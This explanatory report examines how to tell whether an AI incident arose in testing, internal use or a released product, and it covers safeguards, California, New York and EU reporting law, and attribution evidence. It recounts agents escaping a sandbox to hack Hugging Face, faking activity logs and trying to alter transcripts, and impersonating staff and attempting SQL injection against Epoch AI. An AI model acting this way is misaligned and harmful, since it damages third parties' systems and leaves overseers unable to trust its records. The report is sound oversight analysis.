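# Did an AI incident come from a test or from a released product, and can the developer's account be trusted?

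## What do testing, internal use and external deployment mean?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or legal rights. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes this definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Because the definition includes development, an incident need not involve a product. AI companies run their systems to train them, measure what they can do, get internal work done and serve customers. After an incident, the public often has only the company's word for which of these it was doing. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models'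 hacking ability.

### Models, weights and agents

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which developers call weights. Each weight sets how strongly one small processing unit in a network acts on another, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system that people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

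You can't tell from a model's name which weights are running, because developers save copies during training and may also train variants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. One kind, refusal training, changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests. The other kind, filters and monitoring, is separate from the weights, so an engineer can switch it off without changing the model.

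The configuration is the instructions, tools, network access and safeguards that someone runs a given set of weights with. The instructions usually include a system prompt, which is text the developer puts before every conversation in its own app. The configuration can matter a lot. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with extra blocks on biology and hacking, and offers Mythos to vetted customers with looser blocks.

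An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, browsing or using other software. If someone asks Alder 2 to repair a faulty program, for example, the model writes a command as text. Ordinary code, called scaffolding, runs the command on a computer and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. This repeats until the program works or the budget runs out. An agent's transcript is the record of its instructions, reasoning and actions.

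### From training run to release

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or audio. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software rewards good outputs, penalises bad ones and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. Some of these tasks involve running commands or visiting real websites, so a model can affect the outside world while still in training.

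An evaluation, or testing exercise, is a run meant to measure what a model can or will do. It can look exactly like training, since the same agent may attempt the same task on the same computer in both. The difference is that the developer uses the score to update the model's weights in training, but only records it in an evaluation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications, so both may be under way in the same week.

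Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a hacking benchmark, the agent might get a program with a known flaw and earn a point for each working attack. Testers usually run such tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. Organisations other than the developer also run tests. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI systems.

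Internal use means that a developer's own staff or systems use a model for real work, and in this report it covers both released and unreleased models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out a model that writes a company's training code and is also on sale. They count any model whose work shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, and call a model "unreleased" only if nobody outside the company can use it. Their approach fits incidents better, because an agent that damages a company's servers does the same damage whether or not the company also sells the model.

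External deployment means that the developer makes a model available to customers or the public, through an app or a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests. Legal definitions vary. Some developers go further and publish the model's weights, which lets anyone with enough computing power download and run it. Other models are never released. A research model is one that the developer says it built only for internal study. This definition relies on the developer's word because it describes an intention.

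Testing, internal use and external deployment overlap. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Testing and staff use continue after release.

### Five questions in place of one

Incidents are usually classified as pre-deployment or post-deployment. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reported incidents this way, and it labels only 2% as pre-deployment. That share probably understates what happens inside companies because, as Kwon and Casper point out, internal deployment doesn't generate the user reports and press coverage that a product does.

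A more serious trouble with the two bins is that "test or deployment?" asks several things at once. Part of a remedy already exists. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* draw on a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose annotators record separately whether a system was deployed or sold, whether developers or users were testing it, and whether the test took place in controlled or operational conditions. For AI agents it helps to split the matter into five:

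- Which model ran?
- In what configuration?
- Who ran it?
- For what purpose?
- Which real systems could it reach?

Alder 2, which has been on sale since the spring, can serve as an example. One Monday in the autumn, a member of the developer's testing team runs it on a hacking benchmark with the filters off. On Tuesday, one of the developer's engineers uses it to write code for the company's billing software. On Wednesday, a furniture retailer, a paying customer, uses it to answer e-mails from suppliers.

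| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Alder 2, the weights on sale | Alder 2, the weights on sale | Alder 2, the weights on sale |
| Configuration | Filters off; command line and hacking tools; sandbox | Some filters off; coding tools; a login to the company's private code | All product filters on; the e-mail and order tools that the retailer connected |
| Who ran it? | The developer's testing team | An engineer at the developer | The retailer |
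| Purpose | To measure hacking ability | To get billing code written | To answer suppliers |
| Real systems in reach | None, if the sandbox holds | The developer's own code and servers | The retailer's mailbox and order records, and anyone it can e-mail |

Only the top row is the same on all three days. Monday is a test and Wednesday is external deployment. Tuesday is neither, because nobody is measuring anything and no customer is involved. A reporter with only two labels to choose from might call Tuesday "pre-deployment", which is wrong because the model has been on sale for months, or "deployment", which would suggest that a customer was using it.

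An agent doing office work inside a developer, as in Tuesday's configuration, can have more power over important machines than the agent in the benchmark or the one in the shop. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, write to experimental code and start training runs. They also describe staff who can rewrite the system prompt or change which tools the model has, whereas customers normally get metered and logged access through a fixed interface.

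The answer to one of the five questions can change while the others stay the same. If an outside contractor runs Monday's benchmark under the same settings, only who ran it changes. If the developer uses Monday's scores to update the model's weights, the purpose changes from testing to training. If the testing team swaps in an unreleased research model, the other four answers may not change. Attribution means establishing which model caused an incident and who ran that model. This answers two of the five questions and leaves configuration, purpose and reach open. Independent verification means that people the developer does not control check any of the answers, using evidence not chosen by the developer alone.

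It can also be hard to tell which model was involved. On most interfaces, when Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. When the security firm Gray Swan tested how well Fable 5.1 resisted malicious instructions hidden in coding tasks, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. A customer could therefore report in good faith that Fable 5.1 caused an incident when Opus 4.8 had answered the request.

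### Why developers switch safeguards off

Monday's benchmark runs without filters because a refusal hides what the model can do. If Alder 2 declines to attack the sample program, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have managed the attack. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) shows this gap between compliance and ability in models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on questions about hazardous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with openly dangerous requests about half the time and o1 only 10–15% of the time. A tester who looked only at compliance would have thought o1 knew much less than GPT-4o.

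The hidden ability matters because safeguards can fail or be removed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that anyone who steals a model, or downloads one with public weights, can remove its safeguards with a little further training. A developer that wants to find the upper limit of the risk therefore has to test a model without safeguards that suppress its abilities. Anthropic says it ran its hacking evaluations of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off partly to reflect what customers with approved access for cybersecurity work would get.

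Tests with the safeguards on measure what an ordinary customer could do. A careful developer runs tests both with and without safeguards, because neither result can substitute for the other. Anthropic reports no separate hacking scores for Fable 5.1 because, it says, the filters fired throughout those tests and the product performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Someone who read the Mythos scores as a description of the public product would greatly overestimate what it can do, even though the two have identical weights.

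### What follows from "it was a test"

A test can involve a model that is already on sale. On Monday, the Alder 2 being tested has the same weights as the one paying customers are using. If the agent did something alarming that day, the statements "this happened in a test" and "this is the model you can buy" would both be true, and a press release could include only one of them. Customers might be unable to reproduce what happened, because their version has filters that the tested version lacked. Knowing that the run was a test isn't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to the filters, since that depends on how each version was configured. Outsiders can't easily find out by repeating Monday's run, because companies usually keep versions without safeguards private.

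A test can also harm real people. According to the table, Monday's agent can reach no real systems "if the sandbox holds", which depends on cables, passwords and firewall rules. Suppose a technician has left one rule open. The agent, set to attack a practice server, finds a route to the internet and breaks into a dental clinic's booking system. The run is still a test because its purpose has not changed, but the clinic has lost its appointments and never agreed to take part. The AI Incident Database scheme counts tests in controlled conditions as less likely to expose people to harm than tests in operational ones. That rule is sensible as long as the conditions really were controlled, and on Monday the testing team mistakenly believed they were. The filters were also off for the measurement, so the clinic's safety depended more on the sandbox than it does on any single barrier on Wednesday,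 when the retailer's agent at least has its filters on.

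## Why does it matter where an AI incident came from?

Whether an AI incident came from a test or a released product affects what people can conclude about the products they use, whether the developer has to report the incident, and whether public statistics include it. It doesn't change the harm to the victim. If an AI agent breaks into a dental clinic's computers, the clinic loses its appointments whether the agent was taking a test or working for a customer.

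### What a test shows about the product

An agent breaks into a stranger's server only if four things happen: the model attempts an attack, the attack is good enough to work, no filter stops it, and the agent can reach the server. The chance of a break-in per run is the product of the four probabilities, each calculated given that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented, and both columns describe the same model weights.

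| | Hacking benchmark | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts an attack | 50% | 0.1% |
| The attack is good enough to work | 40% | 40% |
| No filter stops it | 100% (filters off) | 5% |
| A real server is within reach | 1% (the sandbox fails) | 100% |
| Break-ins per run | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |

Only the second row is the same in both columns. A break-in during a benchmark proves that the model can carry out such an attack with the tools it had, and a developer that sells the same weights is selling that ability. This was partly the case in July 2026. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

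The first row differs because a hacking benchmark instructs the model to attack something, while most customers want help with emails or code. It is therefore no surprise that the model tried to hack during the test, but it is more worrying if it attacks something outside the exercise. OpenAI's models had instructions to hack, but nobody had told them to break into another company. A customer's agent might also go beyond its instructions to finish a job, and the filters being off doesn't explain why a model would try to do that. But one incident in a hacking test can't show how often this would happen on ordinary tasks, such as sorting invoices. Someone would have to measure that separately.

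The test gives no information about the third row. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so the attack doesn't show whether the filters would have blocked it.

A test incident is most informative about the fourth row, the developer's containment. According to KQED, OpenAI's sandbox had no route to the internet except through one internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained extra permissions and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Hugging Face then detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. We can learn a lot from these facts about how well OpenAI isolated and watched its experiments, but much less about ChatGPT, whose users don't depend on that sandbox to keep a model off the internet. Another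 such failure would put at risk the owners of any server an escaped agent can find, even if they have never been the developer's customers.

Poor containment in tests could affect customers directly, because some products run customers' agents on the developer's own machines. If those machines use the same isolation software as the tests, they may have the same flaw. Outsiders usually can't tell whether they use the same software.

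A product with a lower risk per run can still cause more break-ins in total. Suppose the developer does 5,000 benchmark runs in a week while customers do 10 million runs. With the invented figures, the tests would cause about 10 break-ins and the product about 200. The developer could truthfully say that its product is a hundred times safer per run than the tested configuration, even though the product could do more damage overall.

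An incident in a test of an unreleased model is mainly a warning about future products. The warning can come weeks ahead. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model. How good the warning is depends on what the developer does next, because it may retrain the model, add filters, sell it only to vetted customers or never release it.

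An incident in a released product is better evidence about the risk to customers than one in a test, because the harm happened even with the product's filters on. The sandbox used for tests may have played no part, so the incident is weaker evidence about it.

### One case under three laws

The developer of Alder 2 is now testing its successor, Alder 3, which nobody outside the developer can use. Training Alder 3 took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which makes it a "frontier model" under California and New York law. During a hacking benchmark, Alder 3 escapes from its sandbox, breaks into a haulage company's server and copies its customer records. Nobody is hurt, but the haulage company spends $2 million on repairs.

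### California: 15 days, but for few incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the statute, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. The developer has therefore not deployed Alder 3, and wouldn't have even if an outside contractor had run the benchmark.

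Deploying a new model triggers a duty to publish a transparency report, which for large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. No such report is due yet for Alder 3. The duty to report incidents works differently, because it covers a developer's frontier models whether or not it has deployed them. The developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

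- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and results in harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

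A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

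On the facts given, the developer probably owes California no report. The first and third kinds require a death or an injury. Alder 3's behaviour fits the second kind, since it carried out a cyberattack and evaded its developer's control, but the $2 million in damage is far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that a smaller harm is enough if it came from a risk that might have been catastrophic, because the statute doesn't set a minimum size for the resulting harm. That reading is doubtful, because a risk of billion-dollar damage most naturally "materialises" when damage on that scale occurs.

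The fourth kind is harder. Breaking into a haulage company's server doesn't deceive the developer, but suppose Alder 3 also forged its activity logs to hide the escape. The exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and a hacking benchmark is designed to elicit attacks on practice servers. The exclusion fits tests that deliberately give a model the chance to trick its overseers. The developer would then have to decide whether the forged logs showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which the statute doesn't define, so it's doubtful whether a report would be due.

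The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to its deception clause, not to the other three clauses, so KQED goes too far in describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If Alder 3 had disabled a hospital's server and a patient had died, the developer would have had to report a loss of control causing death, even though the model was unreleased and under test.

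State officials have already considered a very similar real case. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His remark supports the reading that a costly break-in with no deaths or injuries isn't enough. It may not settle how the deception clause applies, because METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, reported only later that month that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

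In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, which describes Alder 3's break-in. Since the incident rules already apply to unreleased models, the biggest practical change would be the lower threshold of harm. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

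Even when a report is due, the public may not learn where the incident came from. The state's reporting form must include whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model", but the statute never defines internal use, so a developer could reasonably answer yes or no for an incident during a benchmark test. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though from January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. Other laws may apply to an incident that SB 53 doesn't cover. California's attorney general relied on unfair-competition law and public nuisance when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

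### New York: 72 hours, from 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, has the same definitions of "deploy" and "critical safety incident" as SB 53, including the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception. The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

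The deadline is much shorter. A developer must report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition matters when attribution takes time. Suppose a break-in has led to a death. On Monday the developer finds logs showing that Alder 3 was probably responsible, and on Friday it confirms this. The 72 hours may have started on Monday, so a report sent on Friday could be late.

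The answer for the haulage company's case is the same as in California. Before 2027, the developer has no obligations to New York under this Act. After that, it probably still doesn't have to report the incident on the basic facts, but whether it does is unclear if Alder 3 forged its logs. The reporting duty could change without a new law, because the New York office may consider additional requirements when it writes its rules.

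### The European Union: an exemption with uncertain edges

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The company must still obey other EU law, and the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". On a first reading, Alder 3's benchmark is exempt.

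The exemption may have ended earlier than the developer thinks. Kwon and Casper note that a company can put a system into service for its "own use". If the developer's engineers were already using Alder 3 to write the company's code, a regulator could argue that the developer had put it into service, even though no customer had access. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but everyday coding would hardly fit that description.

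The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't apply. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 60 lets companies do this with certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if they follow a plan approved by a national authority, normally obtain the informed consent of the people involved, and report serious incidents. These rules are for companies that mean to test in the real world, and Alder 3's testers meant to stay inside a sandbox. One could argue that conditions became real once the agent reached a real server, but that argument is weak because the definition depends on what kind of test the company was carrying out.

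Two articles require companies to report a "serious incident". This means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems on the EU market. Companies normally have 15 days to report, and less time for deaths and the most serious disruptions. Alder 3 is neither on the market nor doing a high-risk job such as screening applicants, so Article 73 does not require a report.

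It is harder to tell whether Article 55 applies before a model is released. The article requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on severity, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't state explicitly whether it covers internal use. Kwon and Casper read the reporting duty as applying throughout a model's life, but Article 2(8) suggests that it doesn't apply to a model that has only been tested.

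It is therefore uncertain whether Alder 3's developer must report the break-in under Article 55. A regulator would have to decide that the duty applies to an unreleased model and that the break-in was serious enough. Repairs costing $2 million might count as serious harm to property, and copying customers' personal data might breach obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The haulage company may have a clearer duty to report the incident than the developer. If the copied records include personal data covered by the EU's data protection law, the company generally has 72 hours to notify the authorities. California also requires hacked companies to disclose certain data breaches. The first official record of the incident could therefore come from a victim that doesn't know an AI model was involved.

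### How databases record the difference

Public collections of AI incidents draw this line in different places. The OECD separates incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Alder 3's escape from the sandbox would be a hazard at first and become an incident when the agent damaged the haulage company's server. This happened during a test, but that doesn't affect the classification.

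The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in earlier research, does have a field for timing. Its values are pre-deployment, post-deployment and "other", for risks with no clear timing. Alder 3's break-in fits pre-deployment. If Alder 2, which is already on sale, did the same thing in Monday's benchmark, the label would be debatable. The Georgetown scheme avoids this problem by using separate fields for release and testing. An annotator still needs to know that there was a test, and often only the developer can tell them.

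A study's selection criteria can exclude tests before anyone counts them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. It kept the 1,123 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment, and further screening for misuse, misinformation and other topics reduced these to 480. The first cut also removed older and irrelevant records, so the drop to 1,123 doesn't show how many tests there were. But a study that selects for post-deployment relevance could leave out Alder 3 however much damage it did.

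The companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of those 480 incidents. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers found the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues sorted the records largely by automated keyword searches, so the exact split may be off. They also warn that the database probably under-records problems that companies find and fix before anyone else notices. Incidents in tests are especially likely to be left out for this reason.

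California's complaint against OpenAI suggests how many test incidents could be missing from the public record. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, at least 53 were undisclosed. If a database had 1,000 incidents and 20 of them (2%) happened before deployment, adding those 53 from a single company would raise the share to about 7%. The effect could be smaller, because many of the 53 may have harmed nobody, and a database that counts only actual harm would leave those out.

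## What can someone outside the developer tell from the evidence?

The victim of an AI agent can usually work out what the agent did, but seldom which model it was or why someone was running it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It pieced together about 17,600 of the agent's actions from its own logs and others it recovered elsewhere, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The public learned whose agent it was only on 21 July, when OpenAI came forward.

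Suppose Alder 3 escapes during a benchmark and attacks the haulage company. The model runs on one of the developer's servers and produces text, such as a command to open a web page. The scaffolding, often on another computer, carries out the command, so the haulage company's server receives the request from the scaffolding rather than the model. The server logs the time, the network address the request came from, the file requested and any account used. The log entry could be identical if the same command had come from a rival's model, a customer's run or a run with the filters on.

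From the log, the company can therefore learn which of its systems the agent reached and get some clues about who ran it. Evidence about the model, its configuration and the purpose of the run is usually on other people's computers. Ezell and colleagues write that an investigator trying to explain an agent's behaviour would need logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. They point out that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning, because reporting to them is voluntary.

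| Evidence | Who holds it | What it suggests about origin | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | The victim; the company that rents out the address may know the subscriber | Which network the requests came from | Attackers can send traffic through other people's computers, and a cloud company's address could belong to any of its customers |
| Accounts and keys | The service that issued them | Which customer, tester or staff team was responsible | People open disposable accounts and steal keys |
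| Benchmark names or questions in requests | The victim, and any website the requests passed through | The agent was working on a known test question | Customers and contractors run the same benchmarks, and a developer may use similar questions in training |
| Pattern and scale of activity | The victim | Software, perhaps a group of agents, was at work | Criminals also run many agents at once |
| Model identity | The developer, the tester, or a cloud company that hosts the model | An unreleased model points to the developer or someone with early access | A released model may be in a test, and agents can misstate what they are |
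| Instructions | Whoever ran the agent; often the developer too | What the operator asked for | An operator can tell the model that a real attack is a test |
| Safeguard settings | The developer, and testers with special access | Filters that are off suggest a test | Vetted customers may have looser filters, and some tests leave the filters on |
| Run records, such as transcripts, scores and changes to the weights | Whoever ran the agent; the developer | Whether the run was for testing, training or real work | Records may be incomplete, someone may have selected them, or the agent may have altered them |
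| Billing records | The developer or cloud company, and the customer | Who paid for the computing, when and how much | A thief's usage appears on the bill of the key's owner, and an in-house run may have no bill |

### Addresses, accounts and speed

An attack on the AI search company Perplexity in the autumn of 2026 shows how much a victim can work out. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), the attacker wanted login details for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service offering models from several developers. The attacker used more than 40 disposable e-mail accounts and about 290 addresses of proxies, which are computers that relay traffic to hide its origin. Perplexity received about 48,000 requests in one 13-minute period, or roughly 60 a second. No person types that fast, but an ordinary hacking script could, so the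 rate alone doesn't prove that an AI model was involved.

Perplexity learned more because the attacker was careless. Its security team found the attacker's own server, where anyone could browse more than 10,000 files. The files showed that the attacker was using Cairn, an open-source program that takes a goal from its operator and assigns tasks to AI agents. Few victims will find this much evidence. Cairn is scaffolding that anyone can download, so knowing its name isn't enough to identify the operator or the model. It is also a tool for penetration testing, in which a company lets security specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses, so someone who knew only the name of the software could mistake a theft for a test.

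The attacker's aim of getting access to AI models also makes account records less reliable. METR (2026) reported that attackers who made heavy use of agents targeted it in May 2026, and that they too may have wanted access to the most advanced models. If thieves had taken one of METR's keys, the codes that let its software send requests to a model, the developer's records would have shown their hacking under METR's name. Because METR tests models, the hacking would have looked like an evaluation. METR would also have been billed for it, and has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

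The model's developer also may not know who a customer is if the customer bought access through a reseller. A company that uses the model through Amazon Bedrock, for example, has its account with Amazon, so the developer may need Amazon's help to identify it.

### Why a benchmark question doesn't identify the developer

On 17 June 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that holds school statistics. Cable, Chiu and colleagues found the traffic in the records of a Portuguese web archive (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The data matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for finding obscure facts online. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

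More than 10,000 of the requests also contained a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI, and 99.6% of those tagged requests fitted the DeepSearchQA question. The question alone might have led someone to suspect Google, which published the benchmark, but OpenAI could also run it, as could a university, a contractor or a business deciding which model to buy. The tag is better evidence than the question, but it doesn't prove who sent the requests, because whoever writes a request can put any text in it.

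When an incident involves a benchmark question, the chance that it came from the developer depends on how many times the developer and its customers ran the benchmark and how much their settings affected the risk. The victim knows neither. Suppose a developer's staff run a benchmark on Alder 2 2,000 times a month and customers run it 6,000 times. If every run were equally likely to go wrong, the chance would be 25%. If the developer's runs had their filters off and were ten times as likely to go wrong, it would be 77%, because 2,000 × 10 ÷ (2,000 × 10 + 6,000) ≈ 0.77.

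Outsiders also can't tell testing from training by spotting a benchmark question, since both can use one. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents left on an old German-language wiki while looking up facts on the web. The agents said they were OpenAI's. The researchers who found the posts could read the agents' messages to one another but still weren't sure whether the task was part of training or testing. The agents' private reasoning might have helped, but only OpenAI has it.

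Researchers can learn more by comparing incidents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines three attempts to hack public data sites in May and June 2026. It ties two of them, against the website Data USA and an Australian government health institute, to the agents on the wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched. Thousands of similar requests also stopped on the day activity on the wiki collapsed, which would be an odd coincidence if two unrelated organisations were running the agents. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, so the researchers had a known case to compare with.

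The method got some support on the day the researchers published. Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The researchers also found similar attempts against Canada's national archive but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of its agents. Even when a comparison points to a developer, it doesn't show which of the developer's models was running or whether the run was a test.

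### What the insiders' records add

A model's name also doesn't show whether an incident came from a test or a released product. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found it acting outside the limits of a test in July 2026. An unreleased model is a stronger clue, because only the developer and anyone with early access could have run it, unless someone has stolen the weights.

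The instructions given to a model are better evidence of purpose. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how the testing company invented a target for models to attack and later discovered that its name matched a real internet domain. In a handful of runs, models tried to get into the real domain. The domain's owner could have seen the attack in its logs, but not that the testers thought the target was fictional. A victim also can't tell the safeguard settings from an attack, because a successful attack might mean that the filters were off or that they were on and missed it.

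Transcripts come closest to a full account, but outsiders can read them only if someone shares them, as OpenAI did when it gave Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, a subset of those from the Hugging Face attack. Transcripts can also be wrong. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), which draws on METR's investigation of that attack, at least a fifth of the agents plainly showed interest in changing their own transcripts, apparently to influence whatever would grade them. This doesn't show that any of them succeeded, but an investigator should ask for copies that the agent couldn't reach, such as the developer's server logs of each request to the model.

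Billing records can help check a developer's account because the people who keep them usually have no part in the test. If a developer described a run as a two-hour exercise but its cloud bill showed four days of heavy use, the difference would need an explanation. The bill wouldn't show what the agents did during those four days.

### What Epoch AI saw in October 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news article, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's website on 20 October 2026 for administrators' passwords and FrontierMath evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. It also had a planted endpoint, an address on the site meant for the agents to find. In three hours the endpoint received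 36,411 requests, more than three a second, and Epoch received 487 messages.

Some agents signed their messages with the names of real Epoch employees. Others claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark's data. When Epoch investigated later, it found more than 200 attempts to open the evaluation logs and an attempt at SQL injection, which hides a database command in text submitted to a website. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents accessed no private data.

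Epoch could tell from this what the agents wanted, but had little evidence to identify them. Asking them over the hotline which model they were would have been pointless, because they lied about who they were. Their interest in FrontierMath was also a misleading clue, because nobody was running the benchmark; the agents were looking for the official answers to ten problems that don't exist.

The explanation came from Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, whose staff found the activity in their agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The staff had given the agents an impossible task to see whether the agents would resort to unauthorised behaviour, and had repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. They had not told the agents to break into websites or impersonate anyone. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch said it had not independently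 verified which models were involved. *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish article from Geekweek, also reports this caveat.

Epoch was right to add it, because its logs were good evidence of the requests but not of the model's name. Trajectory's identification is probably correct, since the company had the transcripts and has no obvious reason to name the wrong model. The news reports that name Gemini 4 Argon all rely on Trajectory, so they add no further evidence. They also disagree on the number of agents. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80, perhaps because it includes later rounds.

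In later rounds, Trajectory moved the experiment to a copy of the website, but some agents reached the real one again on 23 October. Epoch agreed to take part in further experiments from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and its endpoint received more than 65,000 requests. An outsider reading the server log would have trouble telling these requests from the ones on 20 October, because the log doesn't show that Epoch had agreed to only the later ones. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

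### A test for Trajectory, a deployment for Google

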